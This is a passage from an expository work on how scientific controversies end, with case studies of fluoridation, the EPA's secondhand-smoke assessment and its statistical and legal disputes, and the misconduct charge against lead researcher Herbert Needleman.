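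McMullin's "closure" is narrower than the ordinary use of the word, which covers all three ways a controversy can end, so "imposed closure" is a clearer name for it. The test is whether the dispute would resume without the pressure that ended it. Soviet biologists returned to genetics once Lysenko lost power in the 1960s, which suggests that the pressure had silenced them without persuading them.

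Abandonment is harder to recognize. In 1976 Weber published a detailed defense in which his surplus appeared at several thresholds, and nobody tried to answer it. That silence looks like resolution rather than abandonment only because his critics had already published their reasons for disbelieving him. Franklin remarks that perhaps the only way to check the new claim would have been to let another physicist reanalyze Weber's data.

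In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), the philosopher Tom Beauchamp distinguished five senses of closure. Cases from several disputes fit them.

| Sense | What ends the dispute | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Good reasons establish the correct answer | Smoking and lung cancer | Would the evidence persuade a competent outsider? |
| Consensus | The relevant people agree, rightly or wrongly | Most American geologists' rejection of continental drift before the 1960s | Could everyone agree and still be mistaken? |
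| Procedure | A vote, ruling or deadline | The pathologists' vote on rat tumors in 1990 | Would a different rule have changed the outcome? |
| Natural death | Interest fades | The silence after Weber's 1976 defense, taken alone | Can anyone say why the losing side was wrong? |
| Negotiation | The parties accept a compromise | The beryllium limit that Materion and the steelworkers' union proposed together | Did each side accept terms it had not first wanted? |

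The same dispute can pass several of these tests. Three chapters of the 1987 collection deal with the American Psychiatric Association, whose trustees voted in 1973 to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder. Opponents forced a referendum, and about 58 percent of the members who voted upheld the decision. The ballot was a procedure, but research and argument influenced how many members voted. The result settled what the association's manual would contain, though the members had not reached consensus.

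Beauchamp himself was interested in moral controversy. He called his fifth sense of closure stipulative, meaning that he defined it for his own purpose rather than taking it from ordinary English, and he used it to develop a policy for achieving closure. The policy works well where people's interests are at stake. An employer and a union can fairly bargain over how much dust is acceptable, but not over how many people a given amount makes ill.

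Other scholars needed different categories to explain how controversies end. Beder (1991) studied a dispute over sewage on Sydney's beaches, which drew nearly a quarter of a million people to a protest concert at Bondi Beach in 1989. *Controversy and Closure* kept negotiation, sound argument and loss of interest as categories, and added redefinition and rhetoric. None of these lists is complete, and the labels matter less than whether someone can identify the reasons that ended a dispute.

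A company that wants to keep a question open can block some kinds of ending more easily than others. It can refuse to negotiate, and it can prevent a natural death by continuing to pay for new arguments. It can also make a consensus look incomplete by recruiting a few dissenters, provided that observers count them. A procedure can go ahead over the company's objections, but the company can challenge the result in court. Only sound argument can end a controversy without any cooperation from the company, though the public may not hear about it.

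### Latour and the price of dissent

The French sociologist Bruno Latour gave a different explanation in *Science in Action* (1987). He started by grouping evidence with everything else scientists use to support a claim, including instruments, earlier findings, colleagues, journals and funders, and called them all allies. If others start to use the claim in their own work, it becomes a "black box", which people accept without examining how it was established. A dissenter then has to dispute the earlier findings and instruments too, and perhaps build a rival laboratory. The controversy ends when nobody has the resources to continue disputing the claim.

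This account fits the smoking dispute quite well, because skeptics eventually had too many separate findings to contest. The cigarette companies could afford to keep disagreeing in public after most independent scientists had stopped. *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* later used the idea of the black box to measure scientific agreement from citation networks.

Latour's account has a serious gap, though. Dissent was difficult in Lysenko's Soviet Union because a geneticist could lose a job or go to prison, and it was difficult in lung cancer research because the evidence was strong. A theory that considers only how difficult dissent is cannot distinguish these cases. Latour would not let analysts use what nature is like to explain why a dispute ended, since he held that scientists know what nature is like only after the dispute ends. That rule is sensible for someone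 watching an argument as it happens, but much less helpful to a regulator who has to decide whether the winners were right.

### Four ways to study a controversy

In 1995 the social scientists Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards compared four approaches that scholars had taken to public controversies about science.

| Approach | Where it looks | What ends a controversy | How society should decide |
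|---|---|---|---|
| Positivist | Scientists' findings, then the motives of those who reject them | Better knowledge, unless outside pressure interferes | Leave it to the experts, perhaps in a "science court" |
| Group politics | Agencies, companies, professions and citizens' groups | More money, support or political power | Open bargaining, with panels of experts and lay people |
| Sociology of scientific knowledge | Scientists persuading one another | Persuasion and networks within the scientific community | It offers no recommendation |
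| Social structural | Class, the state, the professions, relations between men and women | The dominance of one structure | Change the structure |

Collins's study of Weber uses the third approach. Scholars who write about manufactured doubt usually combine the first two. They take the scientific consensus as given, then ask what the people who reject it have to gain. Martin and Richards called the four approaches "ideal types" because real studies usually mix them, and they also favored combining them.

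A weakness of the positivist approach is that it depends on scientists to say which side needs explaining. An analyst who had followed expert opinion on leaded gasoline in 1925 would have studied the psychology of Yandell Henderson, who warned against it, rather than that of the company physician Robert Kehoe. The group politics approach avoids this problem but offers little help in judging whether a claim is true, and it works poorly once open conflict dies down. Structural analysis can explain why some controversies never start, but its categories are often too broad to explain a particular decision.

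### Does symmetry help the sponsor of doubt?

The sociology of scientific knowledge rests on a principle of symmetry, which the sociologist David Bloor set out in 1976. It requires analysts to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. A historian who looks to Ronald Fisher's dislike of puritanism to explain his doubts that cigarettes caused cancer should also ask what personal or professional reasons Richard Doll had for believing that they did.

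Martin and Richards, who were sympathetic to this approach, admitted that it is not neutral in practice. Readers usually assume that orthodox scientists base their beliefs on evidence, so an account of both sides' interests lowers the orthodox scientists' standing more than the critics'. This helps anyone challenging the orthodox view, including a company that disputes a finding about its product. The company could quote a symmetrical history as proof that the science was only a matter of interests.

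The principle requires scholars to ask the same questions of both sides, but not to find both sides equally credible, because the answers can be very different. One can ask of any researcher in 1954 who paid for the work, who chose the topic, and what would have happened to an unwelcome result. The answers do little to discredit Doll and Hill, but they damage the credibility of the cigarette companies' research committee.

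Symmetry helps a sponsor most when the analyst examines only the scientists and leaves out the people who hired or publicized them. Martin and Richards complained that sociologists of scientific knowledge concentrated on small groups of scientists and neglected power in the wider society. Such a study of the smoking debate in 1958 would have found eminent statisticians disagreeing about confounders and selection, but it might well have missed the tobacco executives' meeting at the Plaza Hotel.

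The dispute over vitamin C and cancer shows how treating both sides symmetrically can lead an analyst to accept one side's argument. The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron held that ten grams or more of vitamin C a day could control or ease cancer. The Mayo Clinic ran two randomized trials, which ended in 1979 and 1985, and neither found a benefit. Pauling's side objected that the trials had not tested its actual claims, a medical example of the experimenter's regress. Martin and Richards agreed, and concluded that the medical profession had closed the dispute politically by denying Pauling a platform and blocking further trials.

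Their account shows that the cancer specialists had interests and used their power, but not that they were wrong to stop testing the treatment. Two failed trials are a good reason to spend the next research grant on something else, even if a determined supporter can find a difference between the trials and the theory. If any such difference is enough to keep a dispute open, no treatment can ever be shown to fail, and a product defense firm can always prolong a dispute over its client's product.

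Some later work in this tradition tried to distinguish genuine scientific controversies from counterfeit ones. Weinel's *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts* opens with the 1969 tobacco memo about doubt. Calling a controversy counterfeit requires judging that one side is not taking part in a scientific dispute at all, which strict symmetry does not allow. Collins himself never thought that doubt about experiments made every opinion equal. In *Changing Order* he called professional scientists "the experts to whom we must turn" for knowledge of the natural world, but denied that they could make political or moral decisions for everyone else.

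### Fluoridation four ways

Fluoridation means adding fluoride to public water to prevent tooth decay. The US Public Health Service and the American Dental Association have supported it since the early 1950s, mainly because children in fluoridated cities had less decay than children elsewhere. Local citizens' groups opposed it, with support from a minority of scientists and dentists. Opponents warned of bone damage, allergic reactions and cancer, and objected to medicating people without their consent.

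On the positivist account, the scientific question closed when the trials showed that fluoridation worked and was safe. The remaining question was why people still objected, which dozens of studies attributed to alienation, confusion or the makeup of the local population. Some social scientists even advised pro-fluoridation campaigners on tactics. The account is stronger on tooth decay, which the trials measured directly, than on safety, because a trial that counts cavities cannot rule out harms that nobody looked for.

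A scholar of group politics would compare what each side could mobilize. Supporters of fluoridation had scientific authority and connections in local government, while opponents had volunteers and a simple appeal against compulsory medication. This comparison explains well why one town fluoridated its water and the next did not, but it treats the evidence as one more resource, regardless of its quality.

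Sociologists of scientific knowledge would look at how dental researchers handled criticism. A few scientists pointed to flaws in the city trials, but supporters, who held senior posts at dental journals and professional bodies, ignored or rejected their objections. Martin has argued that the profession also blocked research funds, denied publication and struck dentists off the register. Such conduct is a reason to distrust the apparent unanimity, though it does not show that the critics were right about the trials.

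The structural explanation is that fluoride let dental leaders act against tooth decay without confronting the food companies that sold sugary products. Martin and Richards call it a "path of least resistance." This plausibly explains why dentists preferred fluoride to a campaign against sugar, but it is little help in judging whether fluoride works, because a convenient remedy can also be effective.

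### Fluoridation reopened

In August 2024, the National Toxicology Program, a federal body that assesses chemical hazards, published a review of fluoride and children's intelligence. It rated 19 studies of IQ as high quality, and 18 of them linked higher fluoride exposure to lower scores. The program concluded with moderate confidence that exposure above about 1.5 milligrams per liter of drinking water is associated with lower IQ. It found too little evidence to say whether 0.7 milligrams per liter, the level recommended for American water, affects IQ.

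The following month Judge Edward Chen of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in a suit brought by Food & Water Watch and other opponents of fluoridation. He found that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams posed an unreasonable risk to children's IQ under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and ordered the agency to respond. He did not conclude with certainty that fluoridated water harms anyone. The agency appealed.

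The two conclusions are compatible. Regulators usually want exposure to be well below the lowest level that seems harmful, often ten times lower. The recommended level, 0.7 milligrams, is about half of 1.5 milligrams. Even if harm began at 4 milligrams, the margin would be less than sixfold. A scientist can therefore say that nobody has demonstrated an effect at 0.7 milligrams, and a judge can still find the margin too small to call the risk acceptable.

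By the end of January 2026, the EPA had released a plan and a preliminary literature survey for a new assessment of fluoride's toxicity. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) describes these as the first step and presents the work as a response to "public concerns with fluoride." The plan explains how the agency intends to find and judge studies, so it is not evidence for or against fluoridation.

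The reopening is consistent with the idea that sound argument can close a dispute, but it shows that the closure covers only the claim that people tested. Evidence that fluoride prevents cavities does not answer a question about IQ. The new studies do not show that fluoride fails to prevent cavities, or that earlier warnings about cancer were right. Supporters were wrong to treat "effective" and "completely safe" as one finding. The conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer was much harder to reopen because it was much narrower.

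Consensus is a weaker guide to safety when it is unclear how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. Dentists agreed on fluoridation, but regulators could not tell from that agreement how carefully anyone had looked for effects on the developing brain. Before relying on a consensus about safety, a regulator needs to know which harms the researchers examined and at what doses.

Chen's ruling used legal procedure to force an agency to confront evidence that it might otherwise have left alone, but a court applying another statute or safety margin could have reached a different result from the same studies. The controversy did not die a natural death, because local opposition never disappeared. Negotiation could help set a fluoride level or let towns decide for themselves, but it cannot determine how 0.7 milligrams affects a child.

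Latour's idea accounts for part of the change. A federal review gave opponents support that officials could not easily dismiss, so dissent became easier. The review mattered, though, because it rested on studies that earlier critics did not have. Group politics explains the timing of the 2026 reassessment better than the timing of the review. By 2026 the health secretary was Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent critic of fluoridation, but the toxicology program had circulated the first draft of its review in 2019. Structural analysis explains the episode less well, because neither the dental profession nor the sugar industry had lost its power when the question reopened.

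The sociology of scientific knowledge is most useful for the remaining dispute, in which scientists disagree about how well the studies measured children's exposure and whether results from areas with more fluoride apply at 0.7 milligrams per liter. If each side rates the studies by whether it likes their results, more research will only extend the regress. The EPA can reduce that risk by setting its standards for a good study before it weighs the findings, and by applying them equally to studies that found lower IQ and studies that did not.

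## Secondhand smoke and statistical proof, 1981 to 2006

In January 1981, when few scientists still doubted that smoking caused lung cancer in smokers, Takeshi Hirayama reported in *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer* that it might also cause the disease in their wives. Hirayama, an epidemiologist at Japan's National Cancer Centre Research Institute, had followed 91,540 nonsmoking wives aged 40 and over for 14 years, after interviewers asked husbands and wives separately about their habits. During that time, 174 of the women died of lung cancer.

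| Husband's smoking | Wives | Lung cancer deaths | Annual deaths per 100,000 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or occasional | 21,895 | 32 | 8.7 | 1.00 |
| Former smoker, or 1 to 19 cigarettes a day | 44,184 | 86 | 14.0 | 1.61 |
| 20 or more a day | 25,146 | 56 | 18.1 | 2.08 |

If husbands' smoking made no difference, a trend this strong would appear about once in a thousand studies. Hirayama also checked whether smokers' wives were less healthy in general. He found no clear increase in their deaths from stomach cancer, cervical cancer or coronary disease. Husbands' drinking made no clear difference to their wives' risk of lung cancer.

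Some of his results were odd. Among farming families with husbands aged 40 to 59, heavy smokers' wives had 4.57 times the risk, more than the 3.8 times he reported for smokers themselves. Diluted smoke can hardly be more dangerous than smoking, so chance probably inflated the figure for this smaller group. Even a doubling of risk was a lot for such a dilute exposure, so an honest critic had reason to look for other explanations.

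### The campaign against Hirayama

The tobacco industry commissioned a critique from Nathan Mantel, the statistician who devised the trend test Hirayama had used. Ong and Glantz write in *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time* that the industry built a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign around the critique, which reached an estimated 80 percent of Americans. The advertisements also cited an American study by Lawrence Garfinkel, whose estimate pointed to a higher risk but was not statistically significant. The British Medical Journal, which had published Hirayama's paper, printed Mantel's criticisms so that Hirayama could answer them, and Ong and Glantz think he and others demolished them.

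Stanton Glantz was a longtime anti-smoking activist, but the companies' own records support his view of their campaign. A Brown & Williamson memo from July 1981 reported that industry scientists believed "Hirayama was correct" and that the Tobacco Institute knew it.

A more serious objection was that some of the wives might have been smokers. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so women who hid their smoking would be more common among smokers' wives and would raise that group's cancer rate. By Hirayama's own figures, if secondhand smoke were harmless and smoking multiplied the risk by 3.8, at least 39 percent of heavy smokers' "nonsmoking" wives would have to be smokers to produce a relative risk of 2.08. Only about 15 percent of Japanese women smoked, so hidden smoking could explain part of the result but hardly all of it.

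The companies pressed this objection by paying for what they called the Japanese spousal study, which Hong and Bero traced through internal documents in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*. The companies wanted Japanese investigators because they thought nobody would believe the study otherwise. Chris Proctor, the chief scientist of British American Tobacco, would direct it "behind-the-scenes," and a law firm would manage it. But Peter Lee, an industry consultant, published it as sole author. Urine tests of 400 married women suggested that 22 who said they had never smoked were smokers, and Lee concluded that studies like Hirayama's had little scientific basis.

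Lee disclosed funding from "several companies of the tobacco industry," but not that one company's chief scientist had run the project. That concealment is a good reason for someone else to repeat the measurements, but it does not make Lee's objection wrong. The EPA adjusted for the problem the objection raised.

### What the EPA concluded

In 1982 the US Surgeon General judged the evidence insufficient to conclude that secondhand smoke caused lung cancer. By 1986 there were 13 studies, and that year both the Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences concluded that it did cause lung cancer. The EPA went further in *Respiratory Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (1992), formally issued in January 1993, and classified secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen, alongside asbestos and benzene.

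The assessment drew on 30 studies from eight countries, most of which compared nonsmoking women whose husbands did and did not smoke. In its later defense, EPA's *Setting the Record Straight* (1994), the agency stressed how well they agreed:

- **Any exposure.** In 24 of the 30 studies, smokers' wives had a higher risk. The increase was statistically significant in nine.
- **Heaviest exposure.** All 17 studies that reported on the most exposed women found a higher risk among them.
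- **Trend.** All 14 studies that examined whether risk rose with exposure found that it did, and the trend was significant in ten.

Such agreement is very hard to attribute to chance. But a bias common to all the studies, such as counting some smokers as nonsmokers, would also make them agree, so the EPA had to address bias separately. It lowered each study's relative risk to allow for these misclassified smokers. It also examined six other possible explanations, including occupation and diet, and judged that none was likely to explain the results.

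The EPA then combined the studies from each country in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies into one estimate. For the 11 American studies, the pooled relative risk was 1.19, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.35. From this the agency estimated that secondhand smoke caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers, 800 from smoke at home and 2,200 from smoke at work and in social settings.

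### Ninety percent or ninety-five

Epidemiologists normally report 95 percent confidence intervals, and the EPA had done so in its 1990 draft. Geoffrey Kabat, an epidemiologist advising the panel that reviewed the assessment, objected in 1992 that changing to 90 percent afterward looked like an attempt to influence the outcome. Schachtman Law's *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests* (2012), a lawyer's detailed attack on the agency, sets out the critics' case.

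The EPA answered that it had used a one-sided test, which checks only whether an exposure raises the risk, while a two-sided test checks for a change in either direction. A 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end, and a 90 percent interval leaves 5 percent. Only the lower end matters when testing for harm, so a one-sided test at the usual 5 percent level has the same cutoff as a 90 percent interval.

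The EPA argued that this was appropriate because smoking was known to cause lung cancer, so the similar smoke that nonsmokers inhaled was very unlikely to prevent it. The agency had used one-sided tests for lung cancer in both public drafts, and 90 percent confidence intervals in its assessments of radon, nickel and dioxin. For children's respiratory illnesses, where it had less prior evidence from smokers, it used two-sided tests and 95 percent intervals.

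Critics called this circular because the agency had assumed the harm it was supposed to demonstrate. The criticism is only partly fair, since the assumption about direction came from research on smokers, not from the studies of smokers' wives that the EPA was testing. But a one-sided 5 percent test does make it easier to find harm, and an agency that plans to use the matching 90 percent confidence interval should say so before it sees the results.

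Anyone with a calculator can check how much the change mattered. Epidemiologists calculate these intervals on a logarithmic scale, where a 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate and a 95 percent interval extends 1.96. The published limits give a standard error of

ln(1.35 / 1.04) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.079,

and the 95 percent interval is therefore

1.19 × *e*^(±1.96 × 0.079) ≈ 1.02 to 1.39.

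This interval still excludes 1. If there were no effect, the chance of a result at least this far from 1 in either direction (the two-sided *p*-value) would be about 3 percent. The EPA had relaxed its standard, as the critics said, but contrary to their claim, its result did not depend on that change. For the most heavily exposed American women, the pooled relative risk was 1.38, and the same conversion gives a 95 percent interval of about 1.08 to 1.76.

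The choice of studies mattered more. One additional study that found no effect, with a quarter of the statistical weight of the other 11 combined, would have brought the lower limit of the 95 percent interval down to 1. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accused the EPA of setting aside 19 of its 30 studies and omitting two recent American ones that had found no significant risk. The first charge is misleading, because the 19 were foreign studies that the EPA had analyzed separately. The second is stronger, because one of the large new studies, by Brownson and colleagues, found no overall increase in risk, although it did find one among the most exposed women. But another new study, by Stockwell and colleagues, found a 60 percent increase, so adding only Brownson's would also have been selective. Both studies came after the EPA's cutoff date for new research.

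### How little could explain 1.19

Jerome Cornfield's inequality was powerful against Ronald Fisher's smoking gene because smokers' relative risk was so large. To explain away a relative risk of 1.19, a hidden trait need only be 1.19 times as common among smokers' wives as among nonsmokers' wives. If half of nonsmokers' wives had the trait, a rate of 60 percent among smokers' wives could be enough.

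That is the minimum, and an ordinary trait would need a somewhat larger difference. For example, a poor diet that doubled the risk of lung cancer would account for the entire relative risk of 1.19 if 67 percent of smokers' wives ate badly, compared with 40 percent of nonsmokers' wives. The E-value measures how strongly a confounder must be linked to both the exposure and the disease to explain an association fully. It is about 1.7 for a relative risk of 1.19 and 17.5 for a relative risk of 9.

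Hidden smoking is an even greater problem. Suppose smoking raises lung cancer risk tenfold and secondhand smoke has no effect. If only about 2 percent of smokers' wives were hidden smokers, and none of the nonsmokers' wives were, the studies would still show a relative risk of 1.19. The EPA had already corrected for hidden smoking, but a small error in the correction could matter a great deal.

The companies had a sound point about small relative risks, and if a pooled estimate of 1.19 were the only evidence against a new chemical, it would deserve a lot of doubt. There was much more evidence against secondhand smoke. The same substances caused cancer in smokers, nonsmokers absorbed them, and the risk rose with exposure. The EPA also pointed out that the link was strong in Japan, where people ate little fat, which counted against the industry's suggestion that fatty diets were the real cause.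 In 1994 Fontham and colleagues published the largest case-control study up to then, and still found an increased risk after allowing for diet. The agency said it would have classified secondhand smoke as a carcinogen even without the pooled estimate, which it used mainly to estimate the number of deaths.

### Sound science and the rule of two

In 1993 Philip Morris and APCO, a public relations firm, created The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. It looked like a grassroots association of scientists and policymakers, with a former governor of New Mexico as its chairman. The two companies planned to make it a source that reporters would trust when questioning scientific studies. The coalition also took up other subjects, including global warming, which made its connection with cigarettes harder to see.

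Philip Morris also tried to change the standards for epidemiological research. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had written a code called "Good Epidemiology Practices," and UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) describes how Philip Morris modified and promoted it. The company was connected to all the seminars on the code held in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000. One aim was to undermine a large European study of secondhand smoke before it was published. Philip Morris wanted the code to discount relative risks below 2, which would have ruled out nearly all the findings on secondhand smoke and lung cancer.

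The number 2 has a respectable use in court. If an exposure doubles the risk of a disease, half of the cases among exposed people would have occurred anyway. Above 2, a sick person who was exposed can argue that the exposure was more likely than not to blame. But a regulator needs to know how many people an exposure harms, and this depends on how common it is. If a share *f* of the population is exposed and the relative risk is *R*, the share of all cases due to the exposure is

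*f*(*R* − 1) / [1 + *f*(*R* − 1)].

| Relative risk | 10% exposed | 50% exposed | 90% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 2% | 9% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 20% | 31% |
| 1.9 | 8% | 31% | 45% |

Under a strict relative-risk cutoff of 2, regulators would have to ignore an exposure that caused almost half of all cases of a disease. An exposure that multiplies the risk by 10 but reaches only 1 percent of people causes about 8 percent of cases, the same as one that multiplies it by 1.9 and reaches 10 percent, yet regulators would have to ignore the second. They would also have had to ignore the link between smoking and coronary disease in the American cohorts of the 1950s, where the relative risk was about 1.7 but coronary disease made up more than half of smokers' excess deaths.

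Common exposures are also at a disadvantage under such a rule, because researchers struggle to find unexposed people for comparison. Many wives of nonsmokers breathed smoke at work. Suppose this raised the group's risk to 1.2 times that of someone who never breathed any, while smokers' wives had 1.43 times the risk. A study comparing the two groups would find that smokers' wives had only 1.19 times the risk of nonsmokers' wives. Robert Kehoe's studies of leaded gasoline had the same weakness, since his supposedly unexposed controls had also absorbed lead.

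A more defensible rule would require stronger supporting evidence for small relative risks, and epidemiologists already work roughly this way. A fixed cutoff instead excludes studies before anyone has weighed them together. Neff and Goldman (2005), in *Regulatory Parallels to Daubert*, describe a similar use of "sound science," in which opponents of a regulation challenge the key studies one at a time until the weight of evidence looks inadequate.

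### The lawsuit over the assessment

Cigarette makers and tobacco growers sued the EPA in June 1993. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds said the agency had "cherry-picked data," the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Faults EPA Findings on Secondhand Smoke Impact* reported that many scientists outside the industry had also criticized the EPA's methods at the time.

On July 17, 1998, Judge William Osteen of the federal district court in North Carolina ruled largely for the industry. The law under which the EPA made the assessment required it to consult an advisory group that included industry, and he found that the agency had left out the tobacco companies. He also accepted much of the case against its statistics, including the charge of circular reasoning, and held that without the change of method there would have been no significant association. The EPA's published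 figures contradict that last finding as far as the confidence interval is concerned. Osteen set aside the chapters on lung cancer but not those on children's illnesses.

The EPA appealed, and on December 11, 2002, three judges unanimously threw out the ruling. Judge Widener, who wrote the opinion, was a lifelong smoker who grew tobacco, according to Schachtman Law. Widener (2002) explained in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* that Congress had authorized the agency to research indoor air but not to regulate it. The assessment therefore imposed no legal obligations, and the courts had no jurisdiction to review it.

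After nine years, the case ended without a valid ruling on the science. Osteen's criticisms of the EPA's methods no longer had legal force, but the appeals court had not said they were wrong. The industry could still cite them, and the agency could point out that his judgment had been vacated.

Another judge, Gladys Kessler, did address the statistics. In her 2006 fraud ruling against the cigarette companies, she accepted testimony from David Burns, a physician who had advised on the EPA's assessment, that the agency had used a traditional 95 percent standard in one direction. Schachtman Law calls this sophistry, since the lower limit is the same whether it is described as one-sided 95 percent or two-sided 90 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but it also means that the lower limit can't be judged reasonable or unreasonable by its name. Whether it was reasonable to use depends on how sure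 one is that secondhand smoke does not prevent lung cancer.

### The Surgeon General's report of 2006

In June 2006 the Surgeon General reported that living with a smoker raises a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30 percent, and that there is no risk-free level of exposure. The EPA had made a similar estimate of the lung cancer risk 14 years earlier, with far less evidence. Studies of spouses could not show directly that every level of exposure carries risk, because no study is large enough to detect the effect of an occasional whiff of smoke. The Surgeon General based this conclusion on the lack of evidence for a safe threshold and on what researchers knew about how tobacco smoke damages the body.

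Ong and Glantz maintain that for any product other than tobacco, scientists would have considered the question closed in 1986. That is probably a little early, given independent scientists' criticism of the EPA in 1993. By 2006, though, the conclusion had held up in large new studies designed with the main objections in mind. It is reasonable to call the controversy resolved, even though the size of the effect remains much less certain than it is for smoking itself.

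A few epidemiologists still disagreed. In 2003, James Enstrom and Kabat had published a large study that found no significant link between spouses' smoking and lung cancer. Enstrom (2007), in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, complained that a 1997 paper by Cardenas and colleagues had combined the wives of current and former smokers. In the combined group, women whose husbands smoked at least 40 cigarettes a day had a relative risk of 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.0 to 3.6). For wives of current smokers alone, the figure in Cardenas's dissertation was 0.9.

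Enstrom's criticism of the reporting was fair, because readers of the paper could not tell how much the result depended on that choice. But the interval around the dissertation's figure of 0.9 ran from 0.2 to 3.9. That range included both no effect and nearly a quadrupling of the risk, so the figure could hardly count as evidence that secondhand smoke was harmless.

### Statisticians against the threshold

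In 1992, both sides argued as if it mattered greatly whether the lower limit of the confidence interval was above or below 1. Many statisticians have since rejected this reasoning. In 2016 the American Statistical Association, the main professional body in the United States, warned against basing scientific conclusions or policy decisions only on whether a *p*-value passes a threshold. A 2019 editorial in its journal advised researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant".

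That same month Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane made a similar appeal in *Nature*, and more than 800 researchers signed it. In one of their examples, two studies of anti-inflammatory drugs and an irregular heartbeat had both found a relative risk of 1.2, almost the same as the EPA's. The 95 percent interval was 1.09 to 1.33 in the first study and 0.97 to 1.48 in the second. The second team reported no association and said its result conflicted with the first, although its estimate was the same and only less precise.

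This argument makes the dispute over confidence intervals much less important for secondhand smoke, since lower limits of 1.04 and 1.02 are practically the same evidence. It also rebuts a frequent objection from the EPA's critics, that none of the 11 American studies was significant by the usual standard. Seven of the 11 had fewer than 45 cases of lung cancer, so they could easily have missed a modest increase in risk.

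But the EPA also relied on the threshold when it counted how many studies had reached significance. Without a threshold, it would have had to argue from the size of the effect, the trend with exposure and the likely biases. Those are better grounds, but an estimate of 1.19 is most vulnerable to bias, which confidence intervals don't account for.

Some researchers defend thresholds for statistical significance. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned in 2019 that without them, people would find it easier to interpret any result as they wished. A task force appointed by the president of the American Statistical Association concluded in 2021 that significance tests, properly used, make research more rigorous. Their concern applies well to disputes with money at stake, where a threshold accepted in advance can stop a company from calling every result inconclusive and an overeager regulator from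 treating every increase as a warning.

The benefit depends on setting the threshold beforehand, which the EPA failed to do with its confidence interval. It also depends on choosing a threshold that suits the decision, since missing a carcinogen and banning smoking needlessly do different amounts of harm.

Steve Milloy, who ran the sound science coalition in its later years, called the assessment "the root of all modern epidemiologic evil" on October 26, 2026. In *Methodology*, a page of his website, he objects that it set a precedent for relying on small relative risks, above all in research on fine particles in outdoor air (Milloy, 2026). He is right that the two cases are alike, since studies of fine particles also find small relative risks. But almost everyone breathes the particles, so disregarding relative risks below 2 would miss even more deaths from them than from secondhand smoke.

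## Air pollution studies and data access laws, 1979 to 2002

When a relative risk is close to 1, the result can depend on which people the researchers excluded and which factors they adjusted for. A critic needs the underlying data to check those choices. Companies demanded such data in disputes over lead and air pollution, and in 1998 Congress gave them a legal way to get some of it.

### Lead in baby teeth

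In 1979 the pediatrician Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published a study of children who had no symptoms of lead poisoning. They measured the lead in the children's baby teeth, which preserve a record of exposure after it has ended. Children with high levels scored lower on tests of IQ, language and attention, even after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

About six months later, the lead industry's research organization began asking for the original data. In *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health*, Needleman (1992) recalled that he shared his data with other scientists but refused the industry because he had seen its technicians distort good data. His distrust was reasonable, since the industry had funded most research on lead for decades, but researchers who decide who may see their data also limit who can check their findings.

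One critic was Claire Ernhart, a psychologist at Case Western Reserve University. In 1974 she had linked lead to lower IQ in preschool children. In 1981 she reported that the link was no longer significant when the children reached first grade, and she criticized Needleman's study. She began receiving grants from the industry's research organization soon afterward.

The EPA was then revising its limit for lead in air. According to *Integrity in science award is neither*, a Fox News column hostile to Needleman, the agency's reviewers first concluded that his results "neither support nor refute" the idea that low or moderate exposure harms children. Needleman omits that conclusion from his own account but quotes a later one, that separate reanalyses by him and the EPA's policy office confirmed the link between lead and lower IQ. The EPA handled the dispute sensibly. Its reviewers found the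 published analysis inadequate and asked for more work, and the agency accepted the finding after seeing the results.

### A charge of misconduct

In 1990 the Justice Department asked Needleman to help with a lawsuit over lead pollution in Midvale, Utah. The defense witnesses included Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, who had been one of the EPA's reviewers. They spent two days in his laboratory examining his printouts. The case ended in a $63 million settlement. Scarr and Ernhart had also written a long document accusing Needleman of unscientific conduct. A lawyer whose firm had represented Ethyl and DuPont, the companies behind leaded gasoline, sent it to the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

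As Needleman understood them, Scarr and Ernhart's three main criticisms were that he had not controlled properly for confounders, had selected children in a biased way, and had run so many tests that some would look significant by chance. Scientists normally argue about such things in journals. A government fraud investigator told Newsweek, for *Lead lies and data tape*, that it was hard to believe a misconduct charge over the choice of a statistical model.

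An inquiry panel at the University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman worked, found no fraud, falsification or plagiarism. But it said it could not rule out misrepresentation and recommended a full investigation. Needleman demanded an open hearing and eventually got one. Scarr agreed, when the chairman asked, that she was suspicious of the work but had no specific charge of misconduct. Ernhart had faulted Needleman for not adjusting for age, but she had not adjusted for it in her own 1981 study.

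Needleman answered the charge of biased selection by presenting the computer code that excluded children with head injuries, a history of lead poisoning or a second language at home. The code appeared 24 times in the printouts he had given his accusers. It is good evidence that he did not pick children one by one. He also claimed that it proved he had chosen the criteria before the study began, but the code cannot show when he chose them.

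In May 1992 the hearing board unanimously found no evidence of misconduct. The federal Office of Research Integrity agreed in 1994 after a three-year investigation, but it found errors in his published accounts, according to Education Week's *Health Column* (1994). LEAD Action News reports that the office asked him to send corrections to the journals, and that more than a dozen researchers had by then documented harm from lead at lower and lower levels. Valley News' *Pediatrician exposed dangers of lead poisoning* (2017) reports that investigators faulted him for not obtaining a representative sample, but did not find that such mistakes had affected his conclusions.

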